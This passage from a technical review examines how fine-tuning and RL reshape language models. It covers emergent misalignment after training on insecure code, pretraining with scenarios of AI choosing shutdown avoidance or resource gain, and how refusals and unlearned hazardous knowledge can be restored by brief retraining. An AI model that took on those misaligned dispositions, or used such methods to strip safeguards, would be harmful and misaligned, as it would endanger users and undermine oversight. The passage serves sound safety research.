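The test of abstention replaced one of the other options with "None of the above", which was then the right choice. After training on a falsehood, models chose this option less often in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 7.23 points (range 4.4 to 17.6). There was no consistent fall for held-out falsehoods, which suggests that the models came to favour the particular claims they were trained on rather than becoming less ready to abstain in general. Rejecting listed options also differs from admitting ignorance in conversation,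 and a model that picks a falsehood from a list may never state it unprompted, although the probability of generating the reinforced statements did rise.

Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 made little difference. When Atmakuru and Goyal tried it on QuALITY, the average memorisation score fell from 5.66 to 5.14, and one of the six models memorised slightly more. This is good evidence against relying on a penalty of that strength, which is common, but little evidence about stronger ones. A stronger penalty would also restrain the correct parts of the response, because the KL term does not depend on whether a statement is true.

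### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its success rate, so answers it gives a probability of 0.7 are right about 70 per cent of the time. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the pretrained GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training made its calibration worse. The model's exam averages were nearly identical before and after post-training, so they couldn't reveal this change.

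Imitation alone can have the same effect. The 33-billion-parameter Llama-1 answers 57.8 per cent of MMLU questions correctly with an average confidence of 58.0 per cent. Vicuna, a version fine-tuned on conversations, gets 58.6 per cent right with an average confidence of 76.3 per cent. If later RL uses an SFT model like this as its anchor, the penalty keeps the policy close to probabilities that are already overconfident.

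RL adds a reason of its own. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of two-option questions, and option A is correct for 60 per cent of them. A calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.6, and sampling from it earns an average reward of 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. Always answering A earns 0.60. The reward therefore favours complete confidence even though the model has learned nothing new about the questions. With a fixed anchor, the odds of A at the optimum are

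1.5 · e^{0.2/β},

because the expected rewards of the two options differ by 0.2. At β = 0.1 the model gives A a probability of 0.92, and at β = 0.05, 0.99. A penalty limits the overconfidence, but the coefficients in common use are too small to prevent it. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes the same pattern in practice, with RLHF skewing the distribution towards answers that were already likely.

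The probabilities of a multiple-choice answer are only one sign of confidence. Atmakuru and Goyal cite two studies from 2025 in which reasoning models hallucinated more than comparable models without reasoning training. This is consistent with a loss of calibration, but reasoning models also write at length before they answer, and a model can produce more falsehoods just by writing more.

### Less varied answers

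In theory, a KL penalty preserves variety by keeping the base model's proportions among equally rewarded responses. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested this in practice in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO, using a KL penalty towards the fixed SFT model with β = 0.05. For instruction following, they used models that another group had trained similarly.

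They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and measured variety in three ways:

- the number of distinct word sequences, corrected for length
- how far apart the responses lie in a numerical representation of their meaning
- how often a classifier finds that sentences from two responses contradict each other instead of one implying the other.

RLHF substantially reduced the variety of responses to the same prompt compared with SFT. On some measures, responses to different prompts also became more alike, so part of the change is a general style across prompts. RLHF models also performed better than SFT models on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles in place of Reddit posts. The comparison uses the SFT model as its baseline, so it doesn't measure any variety that SFT had already removed.

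This loss fits the exact formula, under which the penalty preserves variety only among responses that the reward model rates almost equally. At β = 0.05, a reward difference of 0.1 changes the relative probability of two responses by a factor of 7.4.

Researchers have continued to study the problem as "diversity collapse", in papers such as *The Price of Format* (2025) and, for RL with automatically checked answers, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). How much the loss matters depends on the use, since less variety may be an improvement in answers to a factual question but not in plots for a story.

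### When narrow training changes general behaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other aligned models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then behaved badly on requests unrelated to code. For example, a model could suggest self-harm in response to an everyday lifestyle question. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that this effect, called emergent misalignment, did not appear when the training code was secure or when the prompts presented the flaws as teaching material. Later work found it in models with as few as half a billion parameters.

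One possible explanation is forgetting, in which narrow training erodes the behaviour that alignment training added. Another is more troubling for conservative methods. Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that it takes a smaller weight change to make a model misaligned in general than on one topic only, and that the general solution is more stable. If so, a preference for small weight changes would favour broad misalignment over narrow misalignment.

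Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested whether a KL penalty towards the original model can stop misalignment from spreading. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT on 5,400 subtly harmful examples of code or of legal, medical or security advice. They computed the penalty on the same examples, with a coefficient of 0.1. GPT-4o-mini judged the models' answers to open-ended general questions and to new questions on the trained topic. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

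| Training topic | General: no defence | General: KL | General: selected data | Topic: no defence | Topic: KL | Topic: selected data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 51.6 | 25.7 | 52.8 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 51.7 | 35.8 | 52.4 |
| Security | 26.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 16.8 | 6.6 | 18.2 |

The penalty removed more than 90 per cent of the general misalignment, and results on a 32-billion-parameter model were similar. The penalty also made the answers much more coherent. This is better than the theory of unrelated prompts would suggest, because training did not apply the penalty to the general questions. The likely reason is that the harmful answers and the general misbehaviour depend on the same internal change. Several groups have found directions in models' internal activations that correspond to emergent misalignment,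 and limiting movement in such a direction on one kind of prompt would limit it on others.

But part of the protection came from learning less. Models trained with the penalty gave only 38 to 69 per cent as many harmful answers on the trained topic as models trained without it. Kaczér and colleagues consider this a drawback, since a defence should stop the spread without blocking what a customer wants to teach. The columns headed "selected data" show that a defence can do both. For these, the group added 5 per cent ordinary instruction-following examples, choosing those that an aligned model finds much more predictable than deliberately misaligned models do. They also removed refusals, which had made the answers less coherent. The resulting models learned the topic fully and misbehaved less elsewhere than models trained with the KL penalty.

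Another way to keep the model close to the original is to penalise the distance between their internal activations, but this had almost no effect at any strength tested. The choice of distance measure therefore matters as much as the decision to limit distance.

The KL penalty also hurt performance on a harmless task in which the arithmetic operators swapped meanings, so that a plus sign might mean multiplication. Ordinary SFT reached 30 to 38 per cent accuracy on the three versions with swapped operators, while SFT with the penalty reached 0 to 1 per cent. Such a complete failure is odd because, for a single token, the best compromise between imitation and a penalty of this weight still gives the new answer a probability of about 0.9. Something else, perhaps the way the code scales the penalty, probably made it stronger than its coefficient alone would. The penalty did no harm on questions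 in Faroese, a language the models had rarely seen, where they scored 44.6 per cent with it and 41.6 per cent without it.

The accuracy lost to the KL penalty also depends on its coefficient, β. When the group trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO on grade-school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66.3 to 90.7 per cent without the penalty, to 87.7 per cent with β = 0.1, and to 78.3 per cent with β = 0.3. With β = 1, it fell to 61.3 per cent.

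The protection may also be temporary. Soligo and colleagues found that after training with a KL penalty, a small amount of further training without one is enough for misalignment to spread. A provider would therefore have to use the penalty in every later round of fine-tuning, which it can't ensure after releasing the weights.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) casts doubt on how stable emergent misalignment is. Its experiments reproduced the effect, and a few aligned examples at first seemed to reverse it almost immediately. Much of this apparent recovery came from a difference in response length between the two datasets. Once the lengths matched, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Conclusions about whether a disposition is permanent can therefore depend on superficial features of the training data. The figures for defences, most of which come from single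 runs, warrant the same caution.

### Tendencies planted in pretraining

The dispositions in the experiments above mostly came from post-training. To find out whether dispositions from pretraining survive post-training, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only the training text about AI. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text with most mentions of AI removed. Others were trained with additional synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems in high-stakes situations behaved either well or badly.

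The test has 4,174 questions, each describing a situation with an aligned option and a misaligned one that offers an advantage, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. All models then went through the same post-training, with SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on about 260,000 preference pairs. The table covers the questions whose scenarios were in the synthetic documents. It shows how often each model chose the misaligned option when the prompt identified it as an AI.

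| Pretraining text | Before post-training (%) | After SFT and DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7 | 41.0 |
| Most mentions of AI removed | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 50.8 | 26.8 |
| Misaligned AI, last 1% of training only | 73.5 | 47.5 |
| Aligned AI, throughout | 9.2 | 12.4 |
| Aligned AI, last 1% of training only | 0.9 | 14.4 |

Most of the good tendency survived post-training. The model that had read about aligned AI throughout chose the misaligned option 36 percentage points less often than the ordinary model before post-training, and 29 points less often afterwards. Without the line about being an AI, the gap after post-training was 22 points. The effect extended to questions drawn from textbooks, for which there were no synthetic documents. On these questions, the model that had read about aligned AI chose the misaligned option 9.6 per cent of the time after post-training,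 compared with 38.8 per cent for the ordinary model.

The bad tendency survived less well. When the documents about misaligned AI came at the end of pretraining, a 29-point gap shrank to 6.5 points. When they appeared throughout, the model ended up better aligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen much undesirable behaviour early on may represent it more clearly, which would make the behaviour easier for post-training to target.

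Conservative updates can explain only part of this persistence. DPO implicitly penalizes KL divergence from the SFT model, but the SFT stage had no penalty for moving away from the pretrained model. A simpler explanation is that post-training rarely targeted these tendencies. Its safety examples mainly covered misuse, such as requests for dangerous information, rather than deception or power-seeking by AI. That would also explain why the best-aligned models became slightly worse. The results may not extend to reasoning models, because the post-training included no RL and choosing between two written options is much simpler than acting over many steps.

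Pretraining on text about aligned AI also did not prevent emergent misalignment. All four main models became broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. A disposition can thus survive billions of tokens of ordinary post-training and still be lost after fine-tuning on a small dataset that directly opposes it.

### Do models revert to pretraining?

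Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Language Models Resist Alignment* that models are elastic, meaning that they resist alignment and tend to return to their pretrained behaviour when further training disturbs them. If this is right, fine-tuning would threaten recently learned dispositions much more than old ones.

In their theorem, Ji and colleagues treat a model as a program with limited capacity that compresses a large pretraining dataset, a small alignment dataset and an even smaller disturbing dataset together. As the disturbing dataset grows, the fit to the other two worsens at rates inversely proportional to their sizes. If pretraining used a thousand times as much data as alignment, the fit to the alignment data worsens about a thousand times as fast as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring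 further.

The theorem assumes a particular distribution of the data, and it describes a model that fits all three datasets at once. Real training uses them one after another, and the latest data can have far more influence than its size suggests. The theorem also does not show a return to pretraining, because the fit to the pretraining data also gets worse, but more slowly.

Ji and colleagues tested resistance by saving three checkpoints during SFT and training each on responses from another. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's responses gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, though the gaps were sometimes tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the text is, so a lower loss may mean only that the earlier checkpoint's responses were easier to predict.

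To test the second prediction, rebound, they fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe replies or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more positive examples had higher scores at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The initial fall was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. This is good evidence that a large amount of alignment data doesn't guarantee lasting alignment. It is weaker evidence that models revert to their pretrained behaviour, because the second dataset taught the opposite behaviour directly, and the scores of a model that simply learned from it would also have fallen. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) nevertheless applies the idea to individual training examples.

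Neutral data provides a cleaner test, because any movement towards the pretrained behaviour can't come from the content of the examples. Tice and colleagues trained their finished models on a further 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and misalignment generally stayed at its post-training level. For the model pretrained on ordinary text, misalignment before and after post-training differed by only 4 to 10 points, so a partial return to the earlier level would have been hard to detect. The rebound tests used at most 10,000 examples for alignment training, while Tice and colleagues used more than two million conversations. Elasticity may be real after light alignment training and negligible after heavy training, but no experiment has varied the amount of alignment training while keeping the later data neutral.

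## Whether lost abilities are erased or only suppressed

A model that answers wrongly after fine-tuning may still have the ability it failed to use. Fine-tuning has erased an ability if the weights no longer contain what it requires, and has only suppressed it if the weights still contain this but ordinary prompts no longer bring the ability out.

Even released models fail to recall many of the facts they store. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could answer four differently worded questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 per cent without a chain of thought.

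### Changing the prompt

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan argued in 2024 that a language model infers which task a prompt poses, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the new data. If so, a prompt unlike the fine-tuning data should bring back older behaviour. They recovered some lost abilities this way, for example by translating the prompt into another language.

Worked examples can have the same effect. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the raw pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions. Its score on TriviaQA, where it has to write its own answers, fell from 65.0 to 44.0 per cent, while its MMLU scores rose slightly. They then took 300 trivia questions that only the original model had answered correctly. When the prompt included four worked examples, the fine-tuned model answered 90 per cent of them correctly.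 This is strong evidence of suppression, because the examples show the form of an answer, not the missing fact. Some of the apparent forgetting was only a problem of length or format, since in 77 per cent of these cases the fine-tuned model's answer was merely too long or in the wrong format for the scoring.

A prompt that fails to recover an ability proves much less, because another wording might have worked.

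### Sampling and reading activations

Repeated sampling can find an ability that has become rare. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) used it to check what RL had added to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. On 29 grade-school problems, the base model's most probable answer was wrong and the RL-trained model's was right. Given 64 tries at each, the base model solved all 29 at least once.

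Some of those successes may be luck, and a run of failures only sets an upper limit on the probability of success. If none of 1,000 samples is correct, the chance of success per sample is probably below 0.3 per cent, but the model may still encode the answer. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activations whether an answer was correct. On 9 per cent of about 1,700 questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples.

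A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. A probe fitted before training can also fail afterwards even though the information is still there. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) finds that GRPO moved the directions that encode the difference between reasoning and factual recall, but that the difference could still be read from the activations. Researchers therefore have to refit the probe before concluding that information is missing.

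Changing the activations gives stronger evidence than reading them. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found that some vectors in the feed-forward layers of GPT-2 medium, a small early model, make offensive words more likely. They then used DPO to reduce the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, which left these vectors almost unchanged. Small changes spread over earlier layers had shifted the model's internal state so that it no longer triggered them. When Lee and colleagues multiplied the trigger weights of seven vectors by ten, the score returned to 0.458.

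They suggest that the weights moved so little because of DPO's KL term. They did not test this, and training on only about 6,000 pairs might have had the same result without the KL term.

### Brief retraining

When a little further training brings back a lost ability, it may have restored access to the ability or taught it again. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that separates the two. The researchers trained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. When they then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100 to about 10 per cent within 150 steps. Retraining the model at that point on questions about half of the original people brought accuracy on the other half back to nearly 100 per cent. Retraining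 it after the second task had finished brought accuracy back to 96 per cent. Practice on one person's birthday can't teach another's, so the facts had survived. Zheng and colleagues call such a drop in accuracy spurious forgetting.

In their safety experiment, ten training examples cut Llama-2-7B-Chat's resistance to harmful requests from 100 per cent to zero, and ten examples of refusals raised it to about 99 per cent. This result is harder to interpret, because refusing is simple enough that ten examples might teach it from scratch rather than reviving a suppressed ability.

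*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (Sheikh, 2026) compared prompting with retraining on the same damaged skill. Sheikh trained two copies of Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the base model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems. The first copy was trained on 4,480 solutions once each and the second on 579 solutions about eight times each, after which both solved about 95 per cent of the test problems. After 20 further updates on everyday instructions at a high learning rate, the first copy still solved 94.7 per cent, but the second solved only 59.3 per cent, even when Sheikh opened the reasoning block for it. Adding "Wait" whenever the model stopped early recovered 41 per cent of the second copy's extra loss. Under Sheikh's preregistered criterion, the ability counted as lost.

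Retraining contradicted that conclusion and indicated that the mathematical ability had been suppressed rather than erased. Five updates on new worked solutions closed 98 per cent of the gap between the two copies of the model. Twenty updates on reasoned answers to chat prompts closed it by the same amount, though those answers contained almost no mathematics and so could hardly have retaught the ability.

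### Fast suppression and slow erosion

Two studies from late 2026 explain why performance can collapse long before knowledge disappears. Palit, Draye and colleagues (*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, 2026) trained a small model on facts about two sets of invented people, using separate lists of cities, employers and so on for each set. They then taught it about new people, using only the second set's lists. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly returned although the model never saw those people again, and then declined for good.

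The collapse occurred because early updates shifted the internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the second list. This shift hid the right answers without scrambling them. When the researchers subtracted it from the outputs, the collapse vanished and only the slow decline remained, which came from small changes specific to each fact.

In the pretrained model OLMo 2 1B, removing one direction from the update to each weight matrix restored recall of most of the hidden facts. Recall of the old facts returned on its own only when the new facts were arbitrary pairings of invented people with companies and places. When the new facts followed a pattern, such as a product type hinting at its maker, the shift stayed useful and the old facts stayed hidden.

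In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in their output, but they could still interpret those rules in a prompt until orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps had passed.

Suppression and the loss of representations depend differently on the learning rate η. Adam moves each weight by roughly η per step. Over t steps, a weight moves about η · t if the steps all point the same way, but only about η · √t if they point in random directions. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η when the steps align and to 1/η² when they are random. The time to suppress an ability scaled as 1/η and the time to lose representations as 1/η², so with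 a tenth of the learning rate, a model takes ten times as long to change its behaviour but a hundred times as long to lose the underlying representations.

A model pretrained on English and French behaved similarly. During fine-tuning on English alone, it stopped writing French long before step 100. It relearned French immediately if retraining began before its French representations decayed, but much less well after that. All of these experiments used SFT, and Luo, Lee and colleagues leave RL to future work.

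### How reasoning models recall facts

Evidence on RL comes mainly from factual recall, the ability that post-training seemed most likely to damage in the comparisons of released models. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, found that reasoning models recall facts better than their instruction-tuned counterparts. They compared eight pairs on PopQA, which asks about less well-known people and things, and on the meanings of patent and medical codes. When asked for only the answer, the reasoning model did at least as well as its counterpart on every task in every pair.

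The researchers then instructed the models to retrieve answers from memory by recalling related entities or by working down the hierarchy of codes from chapter to entry. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Task and model pair | Answer only: instruct | Answer only: reasoning | Guided recall: instruct | Guided recall: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 25.2 | 38.6 | 31.0 | 37.5 |
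| PopQA, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 43.0 | 51.3 | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| Patent codes, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 41.5 | 63.8 | 55.3 | 57.4 |
| Medical codes, DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 54.1 | 77.8 | 71.7 | 79.2 |
| Medical codes, Kimi-K2.5 | 69.9 | 90.5 | 87.5 | 91.1 |

On medical codes, guidance cut the gap between DeepSeek's instruct and reasoning models from 23.7 points to 7.5, so the instruct model already held much of the knowledge. The gap on patent codes almost closed too, but about a third of the narrowing came from the reasoning model doing worse. These comparisons don't isolate RL, because the released models also differ in other training, and a reasoning model can think before it answers even when the prompt asks for the answer alone.

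In a controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Instruct on questions that it got wrong and whose subject and answer never appear together in a large collection of web text. They then tested it on other kinds of facts that appear there often but that it had also failed to recall. Accuracy on these rose from zero to 10.1 per cent, against 1.0 per cent after SFT on the same data. Training the model to imitate its own correct answers worked almost as well as GRPO (9.6 per cent) when the current model kept generating new ones, but reached only 2.4 per cent when the answers came from the starting model. Fresh on-policy data thus helps a model recall old facts, just as it limited forgetting in the earlier comparisons. The model still failed to recall about nine in ten of the test facts, some of which may never have been in its weights.

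The group compared the activations of the pretrained Qwen2.5-32B with those of its fine-tuned versions, layer by layer, on 100 medical codes. Statements such as "code 87.15 is a contrast radiogram of sinus" produced nearly the same activations before and after instruction tuning, with an average cosine similarity of 0.976. Activations for questions about the codes changed slightly more, with a similarity of 0.966. The reasoning version also stayed close to the original, but a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's responses had much lower similarity, at 0.892 for statements and 0.808 for questions.

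Zhang and colleagues conclude that post-training changes how a model processes questions but leaves its stored facts intact. The similar activations before and after post-training are only weak evidence for this, because each statement already contains the answer. They show that both models read the statement in the same way, but not that both could have retrieved the answer.

### What KL does and does not register

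KL measures changes in a model's outputs, which can be large even when its knowledge is intact. If the base model almost always answers directly and the updated model almost always opens with a long explanation, the KL between them is large, but a few worked examples might be enough to restore the direct answers.

The opposite also happens, because reverse KL barely rises when a model loses a rare response. If training cuts a method from 2 per cent of a model's responses to one in a million, reverse KL rises by only 0.02 nats. RL with groups of eight responses per prompt would then need about 125,000 groups on average to sample the method once, whereas training on a few written solutions might restore it quickly.

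You can't reliably tell from KL from the base model which abilities are fragile either. Sheikh's fragile copy gave the base model's solutions a lower log-probability than the base model did, by 0.11 nats per token, which is an estimate of forward KL. For another copy, trained once on solutions that favoured the base model's most likely choices, the drop was three-quarters as large, and later training did almost no harm.

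Penalties work better when they cover what training might damage. Chen, Wang and colleagues added a reverse KL penalty on 10,000 general passages to the medical training, and Llama's TriviaQA score ended at 51.6 per cent instead of 44.0, which recovered about a third of the loss. Ordinary training on the same passages lowered the score to 32.9. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, however, the penalty barely helped on TriviaQA. Luo, Lee and colleagues instead penalised distance from the pretrained weights, which delayed or prevented the slow loss of representations without slowing the change in behaviour. A KL penalty on the fine-tuning text could miss this loss.

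### When suppression amounts to loss

Someone who can only type prompts can't recover an ability that needs retraining. After a harsher version of the later training, adding "Wait" recovered only 6.5 per cent of what Sheikh's model had lost, while a developer with access to the weights could restore nearly all of it in a few updates. Facts are often easier to recover. Calderon and colleagues found that letting a model think recovers 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts it can't recall directly. But users must know to ask the model to think. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that even reasoning models recall facts better when told to think step by step, an instruction they don't need for mathematics. Thinking also carries a risk, since a false statement along the way makes a wrong final answer more likely, as Gekhman, Aharoni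 and colleagues (2026) show in *Thinking to Recall*.

Suppression may not be enough for dangerous or private knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) examined unlearning methods, which aim to remove such knowledge, and found that much of it could still be extracted from the models' hidden layers. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) proposes a method that slows the return of hazardous knowledge during retraining but doesn't prevent it. The risk depends on how much less effort it takes to retrain such a model than to teach one that never had the knowledge, so it hardly matters here whether retraining restores the knowledge or teaches it again.

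Access to the weights also matters. A company that keeps them private mainly has to guard against prompts and any fine-tuning it sells, but anyone who downloads an open model can retrain it or edit it directly, as Lee and colleagues did with seven vectors. Staying close to the base model is therefore a drawback in safety training, because an update that leaves most of the network unchanged can also leave the harmful abilities in place.
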